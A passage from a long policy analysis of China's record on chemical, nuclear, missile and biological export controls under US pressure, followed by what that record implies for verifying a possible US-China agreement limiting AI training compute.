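The numbers also depend on American law and policy. Congress gave the president new powers over transfers to Iran in 2000, two years before the three rounds of 2002. The 2025 designations followed President Trump's February order for "maximum pressure" on Iran. American intelligence agencies look hardest where their government is most worried, so they are more likely to find a shipment to Iran than an equally dangerous one to a country they watch less closely.

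The number of sanctions in a year can therefore reflect how much Chinese firms exported, how well they hid it and how well China enforced its rules. It can also reflect how good US intelligence was, how tough the president was and whether the US government wanted a good summit. The case files are more useful than the totals because they sometimes show how often an exporter returned to the same trade and what China did after a complaint.

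### China's replies

China's Foreign Ministry called the May 2002 sanctions "unreasonable" and said China strictly observed its international export control obligations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Washington Levies Sanctions for WMD-Related Transfers to Iran*. After the 2014 charges against Li, ministry spokesman Qin Gang objected to the United States unilaterally using its domestic law to punish Chinese companies and individuals, RFE/RL reported.

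This objection has some legal force, because an export from a company in Dalian that breaks US sanctions may be legal in China. But it does not answer every allegation against Li. The Justice Department said some of his goods were on UN lists of items that states could not transfer to Iran, and Security Council sanctions bind China. Resolution 1540 also requires China to have effective controls, whatever the United States does.

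Chinese officials also complain that the United States withholds its evidence. The 1997 notice supports this complaint, since a Chinese investigator could not have built a case from eight names and a list of American statutes. American officials may share more in private, but intelligence agencies are reluctant to reveal an informant or an intercepted call. The charges against Li and Qiao were more specific and included transactions that Chinese banks could have checked.

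The Yinhe dispute is China's best example of a mistaken US accusation. In the summer of 1993 the United States alleged that the Yinhe, a container ship, was carrying two chemicals to Iran, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, which can be used to make mustard gas and nerve agents. China denied it, and after weeks of argument Saudi officials searched the cargo at Dammam with American experts present. They found neither chemical, but the United States did not apologise.

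American officials were confident enough to demand a search of the Yinhe, a Chinese ship, and they were wrong about what was on board. The case is a good reason to treat sanctions announcements as accusations rather than proven facts. It does not show that later accusations were false, because they concerned other companies and goods. It is also unusual because inspectors could test the claim directly, whereas the goods have usually reached the buyer by the time the United States announces sanctions.

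### Why exports get through

Weak capacity explains part of the problem. In 2005 China still relied mainly on foreign intelligence to discover illegal deals, and it rarely checked buyers before licensing an export or after it shipped. According to a 2014 article in The Diplomat, the authorities could not reach enough companies without outside help. Poor equipment and confused responsibilities would let some exports through even if every official wanted to stop them.

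Small private brokers make enforcement harder because they can close a company, register another in a relative's name and keep the same customers. But they don't account for every case. In late 2004 the United States sanctioned two of China's largest state companies, NORINCO and China Great Wall Industry, over missile-related assistance to Iran. The government owns both and can discipline their managers directly, although, as in the ring magnet case, it may not know what a subsidiary is selling.

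Local officials may also protect exporters, because a factory provides local jobs and taxes while Beijing faces the diplomatic consequences of its exports. Arnold and Salisbury say Li may have had local political connections. The evidence is thin, but China left some enforcement to local governments, so local officials could have protected a well-connected company without any decision by Beijing.

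The most serious possibility is that national leaders know about an export and let it continue. In 2004 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told senators that "in some cases" Chinese companies were working with Pakistani and Iranian weapons programmes without the Chinese government's knowledge. The Congressional Research Service points out that this implies the government did know in other cases. Diplomatic disputes may also affect cooperation. According to The Diplomat, Chinese officials became unavailable for talks on export controls after American arms sales to Taiwan.

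Beijing could tolerate the sales without having planned them. Leaders might see little reason to spend police time on a problem that mainly worries Washington. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish the four explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak capacity | Officials act quickly once they have accurate names and shipping details | They enforce rules on exports that China itself wants to restrict, such as rare earths, much more strictly |
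| Small private brokers | Most illegal exports come from short-lived private companies | Large state companies keep appearing in well-documented cases |
| Local protection | Beijing orders action and local officials delay or warn the company | Exporters survive equally well in places where they have no connections |
| Deliberate tolerance | National officials have good evidence and decide not to act, or knowingly license the sale | China punishes similar exporters even when relations with Washington are bad |

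Weak capacity could explain some of the early failures in Li's case, especially when the United States supplied the wrong company names. It is a much less convincing explanation for the whole period, because Chinese officials had investigated him and researchers in London could trace his companies and factory from public records. Local protection or tolerance by Beijing probably contributed. If China did jail him in 2019 over his exports, it had the power to stop him once its leaders decided to, which suggests that it tolerated him in earlier years. His associate's alleged sales until 2022 suggest that even then officials removed him but did not close the business.

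The most useful evidence on the propellant chemicals would be when Chinese officials received specific warnings and what they did before the next shipment left. If they did not act on an accurate warning, it would be hard to blame a missing entry in a control list, because they could have used the 2020 catch-all control by notifying the exporter.

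## Why China adopted the rules and how long each took

China issued its chemical regulations before the Chemical Weapons Convention bound it, but took 18 years to write export rules under the Biological Weapons Convention. The table gives two delays for each of the seven cases, one measured from the commitment most closely tied to the domestic step and the other from China's first commitment in the same field.

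| Case | Commitment | Step at home | Delay | Delay from first commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled chemicals | CWC ratified, April 1997 | Regulations, December 1995 | 16 months early | 2 years 11 months (CWC signed, January 1993) |
| Chemical inspections | CWC ratified, April 1997 | Detailed rules preparing plants for inspectors, March 1997 | 6 weeks early | 4 years 2 months (CWC signed, January 1993) |
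| Nuclear exports | Pledge on unsafeguarded facilities, May 1996 | Regulations, September 1997 | 16 months | 5 years 6 months (NPT, March 1992) |
| Missile exports | Pledge to publish rules, November 2000 | Regulations, August 2002 | 21 months | 10 years 6 months (letter of February 1992) |
| Biological exports | BWC, November 1984 | Regulations, October 2002 | 18 years | Same |
| Biological declarations | Members agree on forms, 1986 | First return, 1989 | About 3 years | Same |
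| Test monitoring | CTBT signed, September 1996 | First certified station, December 2016 | 20 years | Same |

The missile rules took only five months longer than the nuclear ones if we count from the later pledges, but almost twice as long if we count from China's first promise in each field. A short delay can also mean that officials were already drafting the rules when China made the pledge.

### Medeiros's case for American pressure

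Medeiros argued in his 2002 thesis that American diplomacy best explains the major changes in China's nuclear and missile export policy between 1980 and 2001. For the thesis, he spent ten months of 2000 at a research institute in Beijing, interviewed more than 40 Chinese officials and scholars and more than 30 Americans, and read years of newspapers from China's nuclear and aerospace industries.

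His four case studies cover nuclear exports, missile exports, the dispute over missile defence and the growth of a Chinese community of arms control specialists. He divided the nuclear and missile cases into periods and compared US offers and threats, conditions inside China, and the changes China made in each. He called American influence "major" if China would probably not have acted without it, and "supportive" if it sped up or deepened a change already under way.

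| Medeiros's rating of US influence | Steps by China |
|---|---|
| None | Joining the NPT and the CWC; export control laws for the CWC |
| Supportive | Joining the IAEA and the Zangger Committee; the May 1996 nuclear pledge; export control regulations; the specialist community |
| Major | Missile pledges, including that of November 2000; ending nuclear cooperation and certain cruise missile sales to Iran; controlling chemicals beyond the CWC's Schedules |
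| Negative | Partial retreat from some pledges to the United States, and less interest in arms control talks, because of missile defence |

On these ratings, the United States obtained promises that China would not otherwise have made, but it only sped up most of the written rules. The extra chemicals are probably the ten that China added to Category 3 in 1998. If so, American pressure contributed even to the chemical rules, which China began without it.

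Medeiros found that pressure had lasting results only when Chinese officials accepted the principle behind the request. By the 1990s most of them agreed that the spread of nuclear weapons was bad for China, but few thought the same about missiles, which officials generally regarded as ordinary weapons. China's other foreign policy aims also mattered. Its leaders made concessions when they wanted better relations with Washington, as in 1997, but they also wanted a strong Pakistan to balance India. The government's weak control over exporters was a smaller obstacle in the long run, because leaders could strengthen it once they decided to. The aerospace industry was harder to control than the nuclear industry because it was larger and less centralised and had more reason to sell abroad.

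This account fits the longer delay for missiles, counting from the first promises. The timing of the regulations also supports it. China issued the nuclear regulations seven weeks before Jiang Zemin's visit to Washington in 1997, and the missile regulations two months before his meeting with George W. Bush in 2002. The missile rules are a useful test of the account because Medeiros finished the thesis in June 2002, before China published them. He later extended his history to 2004 in *Reluctant Restraint*.

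But his choice of cases favours his conclusion. He picked nuclear and missile exports partly because China's policy had changed most there and because the United States had consistently concentrated on them. He left out biological exports for lack of public information and discussed chemical exports only briefly. He acknowledged that some changes had several causes, and that he needed classified records to measure how much change a given amount of pressure produced.

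Other governments also pressed China. In the 1980s Britain and France, like the United States, made IAEA membership a condition of nuclear trade with China. Israel, which sold military technology to China, reportedly urged China to limit missile sales in the Middle East. Medeiros thought Israel probably contributed to China's decision to cancel a sale of M-9 missiles to Syria, but he found too little evidence to say how much.

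### Missile defence and Taiwan

American policy could also push China away from its commitments. In the late 1990s the United States was planning defences against long-range missiles, which might have stopped the small nuclear force that China relied on for retaliation. It was also considering shorter-range defences for Taiwan. According to Medeiros, these plans led China to go back on some of its missile pledges. In 2001 Medeiros reported that Chinese companies had apparently become more active in exporting missile technology, especially to South Asia. The timing is consistent with China using the exports to signal its opposition to the American plans, but the companies also had a financial motive.

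Medeiros traces the problem partly to how the United States negotiated. Through years of private bargaining, Chinese officials came to see their pledges as favours to Washington that they could withdraw if relations worsened. They wanted the United States to limit its arms sales to Taiwan in return for limits on China's missile sales, but the United States refused to treat the two as the same kind of problem.

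The dispute over Taiwan also disrupted a commitment that China had made to the UN. China had reported its arms trade to the UN Register of Conventional Arms every year since the register began, but it did not report its trade for 1997 or 1998. According to Gill and Medeiros in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, the official reason was that the United States had listed its arms exports to Taiwan in the register, although Taiwan is not a UN member.

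China sometimes adopted rules despite these disputes. In June 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited American and Russian missile defences. China published its missile export regulations about ten weeks later. Either Beijing cared more about the coming summit than about the withdrawal, or it thought it gave up little by publishing rules that left officials free to approve sales.

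### International image

China signed the test ban treaty under pressure from many countries. According to Gill and Medeiros, Japan suspended grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995, and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan protested about fallout from the Lop Nor test site. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing.

The decision divided the Chinese government. Military officers and weapons scientists argued that China was not technically ready to stop testing. The Foreign Ministry replied that China's standing as a responsible great power was at stake, and the leadership agreed. The military did get time for more tests, and China carried out six in the 25 months to July 1996, about twice its usual rate. Gill and Medeiros add that Chinese weapons designers may have been further ahead than Western experts realised, which would have made the treaty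 easier to accept.

Concern for its image explains why China signed the nuclear test ban treaty, but not why it took another 20 years to get a monitoring station certified. A nuclear test makes headlines around the world, but few people notice an uncertified station.

China's concern for its image also helps to explain some quick, easy steps. In August 1995 the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum for Asia and the Pacific, encouraged its members to publish statements of defence policy. China issued its first arms control white paper three months later, though most of the information in it was already public. Its declarations under the biological weapons treaty were similarly easy, because the forms were confidential and nobody checked them. China began filing them in 1989, four years before the earliest known US report questioning its compliance with the treaty.

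### Technology and trade

China's wish for American technology mattered less than the bargains make it seem. Jiang gave up nuclear sales to Iran mainly to improve relations with Washington. Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros that the nuclear industry had not pushed hard for the agreement with the United States. The industry could already buy reactor technology from Russia, France and Canada.

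Satellite launches mattered more in the missile talks because they earned money for the same aerospace industry that sold missiles. But the United States resumed licensing launches in return for China's promise alone, so they do not explain why China later published the regulations. By August 2002 China had other reasons to do so, including new US sanctions and the approaching summit.

Trade better explains the chemical rules. Since April 2000, the Chemical Weapons Convention has barred its members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. A country with a growing chemical industry would have lost customers and suppliers by staying out. To join, it needed rules requiring companies to report their production.

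Trade could also work against controls. Companies that made cruise missiles objected when the government stopped sales to Iran in 1997, which cost them significant revenue, according to Gill and Medeiros.

### China's own security

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the clearest case of China acting quickly without American pressure. Japan's wartime chemical attacks gave China its own reasons to want a ban, and it had supported one since the 1970s. It took part in the treaty negotiations from the early 1980s and later put a vice-premier in charge of carrying out the Convention. Medeiros accepts that the United States had no influence on China's decision to join.

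China's decision to join the NPT also had little to do with American pressure. China had long objected that the treaty restrained countries without nuclear weapons while the superpowers built more. In the late 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union began to make progress on arms control, which weakened this objection, especially among Chinese military officers. More developing countries had also joined the treaty. Medeiros concludes that China had virtually decided to sign by early 1990. He thinks China's isolation after the Tiananmen killings affected only the timing. China announced the decision in August 1991 during a visit by Japan's prime minister, the first visit there by a leader of the G7 group of rich democracies since 1989.

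China's security interests explain its export rules less well. A country can oppose the spread of nuclear weapons in general and still help a friendly neighbour, as China did with Pakistan. Similarly, China had good reason to fear biological weapons, since Japan had used them there too, but it went 18 years without a dedicated export regulation.

### The growth of a specialist community

Before 1978 China had almost no one who worked on arms control. It then began to take part in UN disarmament meetings, and in 1980 it joined the Conference on Disarmament, the main negotiating forum in Geneva. Taking part meant China immediately needed people who understood the subject. In 1982 the Foreign Ministry set up a disarmament division with five officials, and a year later it created the post of ambassador for disarmament. The first ambassador, Qian Jiadong, was a senior diplomat with no experience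 in the field.

Other parts of the government followed as the negotiations reached their work:

- A defence information centre formed a group of three to five people in 1983 to give the diplomats technical advice.
- The nuclear industry began to study safeguards after China joined the IAEA in 1984.
- Military intelligence sent more than 20 officers to Geneva over the years to follow the talks.
- Nuclear weapons scientists took up arms control in the late 1980s, and so did a team of five in the aerospace ministry, whose members advised the Foreign Ministry without pay.

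American institutions helped train these specialists. Stanford University hosted Chinese scholars from the early 1980s, and such exchanges helped bring about China's first international arms control conference in 1988. Some of the visitors later started research programmes at Chinese universities, and some of their students went into government. By 2001 China had three or four times as many specialists as 20 years earlier, according to Medeiros.

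In 1997 the Foreign Ministry created a full department for arms control, although the ministry as a whole was shrinking. The department had four divisions: one for nuclear issues, one for chemical and biological weapons, one for missiles and conventional arms, and one for research. Its first head, Sha Zukang, had started in the small disarmament division in the 1980s.

The specialists probably made the later rules better and easier to write. The nuclear regulations of 1997 and the missile regulations of 2002 both used detailed international lists, which officials had to understand before they could adapt them. But the growth of the specialist community does not explain the timing. China had a Foreign Ministry division for biological weapons by the late 1990s, yet it issued the biological export rules only in 2002. It also had enough seismologists and physicists to run monitoring stations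 long before 2016.

The training programmes also complicate Medeiros's argument. He treats China's acceptance of nonproliferation and its administrative capacity as conditions that helped or hindered American pressure. If American universities and negotiators helped to create both conditions, the effects of pressure are hard to separate from those of persuasion.

### How the explanations fit the delays

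American pressure fits the nuclear and missile cases best and the chemical regulations poorly, since those came early and without it. There was some pressure over biological exports, but it was weak. In January 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told a senator in writing that the United States was concerned about transfers of dual-use biological items to Iran, and in January 2002 the United States sanctioned Chinese exporters over chemical and biological goods. China issued the biological rules in October 2002, the month Jiang met Bush. The summit may have affected their timing, but so may the general overhaul of export law that year.

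The delays were shortest where China faced a fixed date or someone was waiting for a result. The Chemical Weapons Convention had a set date for entry into force, after which China had to submit declarations and receive inspectors. Before the 1997 and 2002 summits, American officials were waiting for regulations and could withhold something if China didn't issue them. Nobody set a deadline for biological export rules or monitoring stations. Seven cases are too few to prove a rule, and the biological declarations are a partial exception, since China began filing them even though it faced no penalty for refusing.

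How much China had to give up at each step also mattered. The chemical rules placed duties on thousands of companies but did not stop China from doing anything its leaders wanted to do. Missile controls threatened export earnings and a way to pressure Washington over Taiwan. Monitoring stations continuously sent data abroad from a country with a secretive military.

### The complaint about supplier regimes

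China's criticism of nonproliferation rules began with the NPT. In June 1968 the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, called the treaty "A Nuclear Collusion Plotted by the United States and the Soviet Union". China later made a similar complaint about supplier regimes, saying that a few rich countries had written the guidelines among themselves and expected others to obey them. It also objected that these countries kept their own weapons and technology while limiting what developing countries could buy.

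The complaint had some merit, since the missile guidelines did not cover strike aircraft. But China also had a commercial interest in making it, because its companies would have lost business under the guidelines. China could drop the complaint more easily once it had joined the two nuclear supplier groups. The missile regime did not admit China, so China still has no say in the rules it copied from that regime.

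In its white paper of November 2025, China's State Council Information Office promises to defend the NPT, which China once attacked. It also supports the "authority, universality and effectiveness" of nonproliferation regimes. It still makes the older complaint when it criticizes "a handful of countries" that "restrict developing countries' peaceful use of science and technology in the name of nonproliferation". It accuses these countries of a "small yard with high fences" mentality, a reference to the American policy of tightly guarding a limited set of advanced technologies. It also objects to double standards and to attempts to replace the UN as the place where states make such rules.

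The main change is that China used to reject the rules themselves and now mostly objects to how other countries use them. It has good reason to be careful in its criticism, because it runs its own large export control system. Its 2020 Export Control Law also allows it to retaliate against countries that abuse export controls to harm its security. China can therefore present itself as a defender of developing countries' access to technology while restricting exports for its own national security.

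### Whether the levers of the 1990s still exist

Most of what the United States offered China in the 1990s has lost its value or is no longer available. China now builds and exports its own reactors, so an American nuclear agreement is worth less to it. The United States later stopped approving satellite launches on Chinese rockets. Congress gave up the leverage of its yearly review of China's trade status when it made normal trade relations permanent in 2000. Japan has ended the aid programme that it once suspended over China's nuclear tests.

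Sanctions also put less pressure on Beijing than they once did. In 2002 Medeiros already thought American nonproliferation sanctions did China very little harm and that its leaders increasingly ignored the embarrassment of being sanctioned. A Treasury listing may still stop a particular exporter, but it gives Beijing little reason to write a new regulation.

The United States could still use access to its technology as leverage. In the 1990s it could offer China more access and threaten to take it away. It has since restricted much of the advanced technology China wants, so it would now have to offer to lift controls it considers important for its own security. China would also value concessions on missile defence and arms sales to Taiwan, but these raise the same problem. The United States refused to trade Taiwan arms sales for missile controls even when China was much weaker.

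China made some of its largest concessions of 1997 to improve relations with Washington, which had been strained since Tiananmen. Jiang wanted a successful state visit to help repair them. A summit can still give officials a deadline, but China's leaders need American approval less today, and promises made to improve relations are easy to abandon when relations get worse.

Pressure from developing countries may have lasted longer. China cited the appeals of non-nuclear states when it stopped testing in 1996, and in 2025 it still claimed to support the developing world's demands for arms control. China would find it awkward to stand alone against a measure that most of these countries wanted. Such pressure works best on visible decisions, such as signing a treaty, and is much weaker on the technical and legal work that follows.

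## What the record implies for an AI agreement

China and the United States have agreed to discuss the risks of AI, but neither has accepted an international limit on how its companies develop it. Whether China could carry out such a limit at home is therefore hypothetical, but the earlier cases offer some evidence, because many duties in AI treaty proposals resemble ones China has taken on for chemicals, dual-use exports or nuclear monitoring.

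### Where the talks stand

In Washington in September 2026, Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese officials still call it AI.

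Even the incident channel would need new domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make major AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other. The channel would likely be used if, for example, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, broke into computers in the other country.

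Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement is a political pledge, like China's early promises on missiles. This description of it comes from an American official, and in 1991 the two governments described the same missile promise differently.

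Neither side seems close to accepting more. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump rejected any global regulation that could restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. On the day he met Xi, a new US rule further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in December.

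### Five duties and their nearest precedents

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban countries from developing such AI until researchers know how to make it safe. A milder agreement could drop the ban and still use many of the same verification methods.

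The draft measures training, the process that produces an AI model, by the number of mathematical operations (FLOP) it takes. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only about a week to reach 10^22. The chip limit would therefore be much better at preventing banned training runs than at preventing smaller, unapproved ones.

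The table also includes a proposal for sensors from *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an Uppsala University analysis of past inspection systems by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari.

| Duty | Proposed version | Nearest Chinese precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Declare large computing sites | Locate and monitor every group of chips above the 16-chip limit | Chemical declarations, which covered 1,450 plant sites for 2022 |
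| License training runs | Approval from 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | Five-year production permits for controlled chemicals; approval of risky biotechnology research |
| Control exports | No AI chips or chipmaking equipment for countries outside the agreement | Dual-use export licences |
| Admit inspectors | Continuing physical access to chips, at least at first | More than 540 OPCW industry inspections |
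| Host sensors | A network that collects data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing | Nuclear test monitoring stations |

Declarations of chemical plants are the closest match for an AI agreement, but declarations of servers could go out of date faster, because a company can move a rack to another building in a day.

Licensing is a weaker match for AI. A chemical permit covers a plant with a known product, and officials can compare the plant's capacity with the approved design. AI developers cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. The 2020 Biosecurity Law is a closer precedent in this respect, because it requires officials to sort research by risk before it starts.

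The ban would also require China to stop its leading companies from doing what they already do, which the chemical rules never required. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train its R1 model, four times the limit they propose.

The difficulty of controlling AI exports depends on what is being exported. China wants to buy the most advanced AI chips, so rules on selling them would mostly bind the United States and its allies. But China also exports models, and companies such as DeepSeek let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for free. These downloads have no buyer to sign an end-user certificate. China's 2002 biological export rules exempted knowledge in the public domain, and the same exemption in an AI rule would leave these models uncontrolled.

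Chinese companies are used to OPCW inspectors who leave within a few days, so inspectors who stay beside AI chips for months would be new to them. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant monitoring devices on the chips will eventually reduce the need for visits.

The draft also provides for challenge inspections, which an Executive Council would approve. At first, the council would consist only of the United States and China, and it would make new decisions by consensus. If that rule applies to challenge inspections, China could block an inspection of its own sites, which no state can do alone under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

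Sensors are the part of an AI agreement that would differ most from its precedent, the nuclear monitoring stations. Stations abroad can detect an explosion in China, but not a training run. Satellites can show a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but not what its chips are calculating. A network of AI sensors would therefore depend much more on the host country's cooperation, and China was slow to get even its nuclear monitoring stations certified.

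### A declaration system for data centres

Suppose China joined an AI agreement and adapted its system of chemical declarations to computing. A cloud company in Guizhou, a south-western province with many data centres, runs a site with 20,000 advanced chips.

The government would first have to set a threshold. Under the 16-chip limit, three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would count, so the rule would cover many universities and hospitals. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids some of the burden of such a broad rule by requiring many plants to report but opening only the larger ones to inspection. China could likewise require a short form from any site above 16 chips and allow inspections only at sites above, for example, 1,000. The limits would go in a separate list, as the controlled chemicals do.

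The Guizhou company would file one form on the past year and another on the year ahead, covering its chips, electricity use and any large training runs. If the company also had to report changes to its forecast in advance, as chemical companies do, officials would have time to object to a training run before it began.

A chemical company knows what its plant makes, but a cloud company rents chips to customers and may not know what they are training. The data centre and its customer could each record the rental, as buyers and sellers of Category 2 chemicals do, so that officials could compare the two records. Officials would also have to add up each customer's rentals nationwide. Otherwise a developer could split one large training run between five provinces, and officials in each province would see only a small one.

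The provincial industry department would then check the forms and visit the site. It could compare the declared chips with purchase records and electricity bills. But the province may have reasons not to check closely. It may have sought the data centre for its investment and taxes, and under the chemical rules each level of government also pays for its own checks. Local officials do not control the electricity figures from the state grid companies, which answer to Beijing, so those figures would provide a separate check.

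Smuggled chips would create a problem that the chemical system does not have. A company that honestly declared chips brought into China in breach of US export controls would expose itself and its suppliers to American penalties. The two governments would probably need to agree on an amnesty for existing chips, because otherwise many companies would have a reason to lie in their first declaration.

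The province would send its figures to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which already prepares the chemical declarations. That ministry also promotes China's technology industry, so other ministries would need to check its work, as a joint meeting of 17 government bodies does for chemicals. A data-centre regulation that exempted the armed forces, as the Biosecurity Law largely does, would have a larger gap, because it would leave out military computing sites, which worry the United States most.

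China would send the combined declaration to the treaty organisation, which would choose sites to visit. Inspectors could count the chips, read their serial numbers and check the electricity records. If 200 Chinese sites were open to inspection and the organisation made 33 visits a year, as the OPCW does, each site would be visited about once every six years, compared with an average of once every 42 years for chemical plants.

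Inspecting a data centre would be harder than inspecting a chemical plant. Chemicals leave traces in pipes and waste, but a data centre operator given the 48 hours' notice that a Schedule 2 plant gets could stop a training run and delete the records before inspectors arrived. Operators would therefore have to keep tamper-proof logs all year. They could also save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could then repeat a short part of the run and check whether it produced the next saved copy, much as chemical inspectors test a sample. To do this, they would need the company's code and some of its data, which are among its most valuable secrets.

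### Why AI would be harder to control than chemicals

Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that sarin has no civilian use, while the same group of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors of an AI agreement would therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, rather than whether a substance is present. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a milder version of this problem by monitoring the amounts of chemicals that companies make. Scher and colleagues similarly propose limiting the amount of computing used in training, so that inspectors would not have to judge every use. However, their ban would also stop large harmless models.

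AI also matters far more to China's leaders than most controlled chemicals do, so an AI agreement with real limits would require China to give up more than the chemical rules or even the missile controls did.

Secrets would also be a greater worry. An inspector at a chemical plant might learn something about a process, but an inspector in a data centre might be able to copy an entire trained model, which fits on a few disks. China already wants OPCW inspectors to have less discretion, and it would have a stronger reason to restrict inspectors in a data centre. American companies would worry about Chinese inspectors for the same reason.

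The rules in an AI agreement would go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. After three years, developers would need one twenty-seventh as much, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^22 to cover equally capable models. China kept its first detailed rules on controlled chemicals for 21 years. It can change control lists and impose temporary export controls much faster, but a limit set by treaty could change only when both governments agreed.

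Officials could find the companies that train the most advanced AI models without a survey like the one in Xinjiang, because few companies can afford to train them and their data centres use too much electricity to hide easily. This makes the task easier, but large companies can also have great influence over the offices that regulate them. Chip smuggling, which involves small brokers, is more like Li Fangwei's missile trade.

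### Chinese views of verification

Many Chinese strategists distrust arms control. According to The Diplomat's *The United States, China and the Future of Arms Control* (2020), they see it as a tool that stronger countries use to undermine the security of weaker ones, and they doubt that it can stabilise relations with Washington. The article adds that the Chinese bureaucracy lacked the expertise to initiate concrete proposals, although China had far more specialists by 2020 than in the 1980s.

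This view fits China's secrecy about its nuclear weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* links this secrecy to the arsenal's defensive purpose. A country with fewer weapons has more to lose if an enemy learns where they are. China could make a similar argument about AI as long as it has fewer advanced chips than the United States, because a full declaration would show Washington how far behind China was and which sites mattered most.

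Outsiders can study China's position from public material, as Zhao (2022) does in *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification*, a review of the country's mainstream thinking and practice. China's official policy papers are less specific. The Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* finds that China's principles have limited practical effect because they lack operational detail and verification commitments. It also finds that China prefers to work through the United Nations and is less willing to join smaller arrangements.

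China has taken the same position on AI. After the September summit, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed the talks with Washington but said the UN should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump's rejection of global regulation makes such a role unlikely.

China has accepted inspections even though its strategists distrust arms control. It has let OPCW inspectors into chemical plants for almost thirty years and wants more inspectors at the sites of abandoned Japanese chemical weapons. It accepts verification most readily when the rules are detailed, other countries face the same duties and inspectors stay away from its military.

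### The case that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any AI arms control agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence research group. They argue that China favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They expect American companies to obey a treaty because the courts would enforce it, but they expect the Communist Party to make sure that Chinese companies disobeyed it. They also argue that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so an agreement that slowed the United States would help China catch up.

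Dodge and Hochberg's technical objection to a treaty is that AI gives inspectors nothing useful to count. The same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign, with no visible change between the two. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing equipment and expertise. According to a note at the end of their paper, Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing the technical objection, using ideas from a conversation with one of them.

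Their evidence about China's intentions is thin. They accuse China of evading trade agreements, but their examples of cheating on arms control are Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union. China's own record with the Chemical Weapons Convention does not fit their prediction well. The government issued regulations before the treaty bound it, collects data from well over a thousand plants and has admitted hundreds of inspection teams. A government that meant its companies to ignore the rules would probably not go to this much trouble. But the Convention required Chinese leaders to give up little that they wanted, so this record cannot show how they would treat a limit on AI.

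Other parts of the record support the sceptics more. China kept building reactors at Chashma despite a condition in its own regulations, and it probably tolerated Li's exports for years. The United States also accuses it of hiding a past biological weapons programme and a nuclear test in 2020, though the public evidence isn't enough to settle either charge. According to Weitz's *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*, the alleged test was very small, with an estimated yield equal to about five tons of conventional explosive.

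In the best-documented disputes, China read vague wording in its own favour, as with the range of the M-11 missile, or claimed that an old agreement covered a new reactor. It did not need to break a clear promise in secret. American negotiators should therefore expect arguments about what counts as a training run, a new model or a single data centre. Exact definitions would prevent some of these disputes but would not stop a secret project. Successful cheating leaves no public record, so the absence of proven cases is only weak reassurance.

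The technical objection also creates a problem for the policy Dodge and Hochberg prefer. To deny China advanced chips, the United States has to know where the chips go, and an agreement could use the same information. Dodge and Hochberg admit that some chips get past current controls. In 2025 Singapore charged three men over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, and at least 11 Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. Export controls can be useful even if they stop only part of the trade, because they raise China's costs, but an agreement needs better information because one large hidden site could defeat its purpose.

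### Weak regulators and local protection

An agreement could also fail in China even if its leaders never decided to cheat. Some treaty proposals rely on national regulators that are independent of politicians and can close a company's projects or revoke its licence. China's political system does not give regulators that independence. A ministry might start by enforcing the rules and then overlook a small violation by a company that national leaders wanted to succeed.

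The ring magnet sale shows the danger of a regulator that belongs to the company it is supposed to control. China separated the two in 1998, so it can fix a conflict of interest without making a regulator independent of the Communist Party. For an AI agreement, asking for independence from the Party would be less realistic than asking that the responsible office have no stake in AI companies, employ enough engineers and produce records that foreign inspectors can check.

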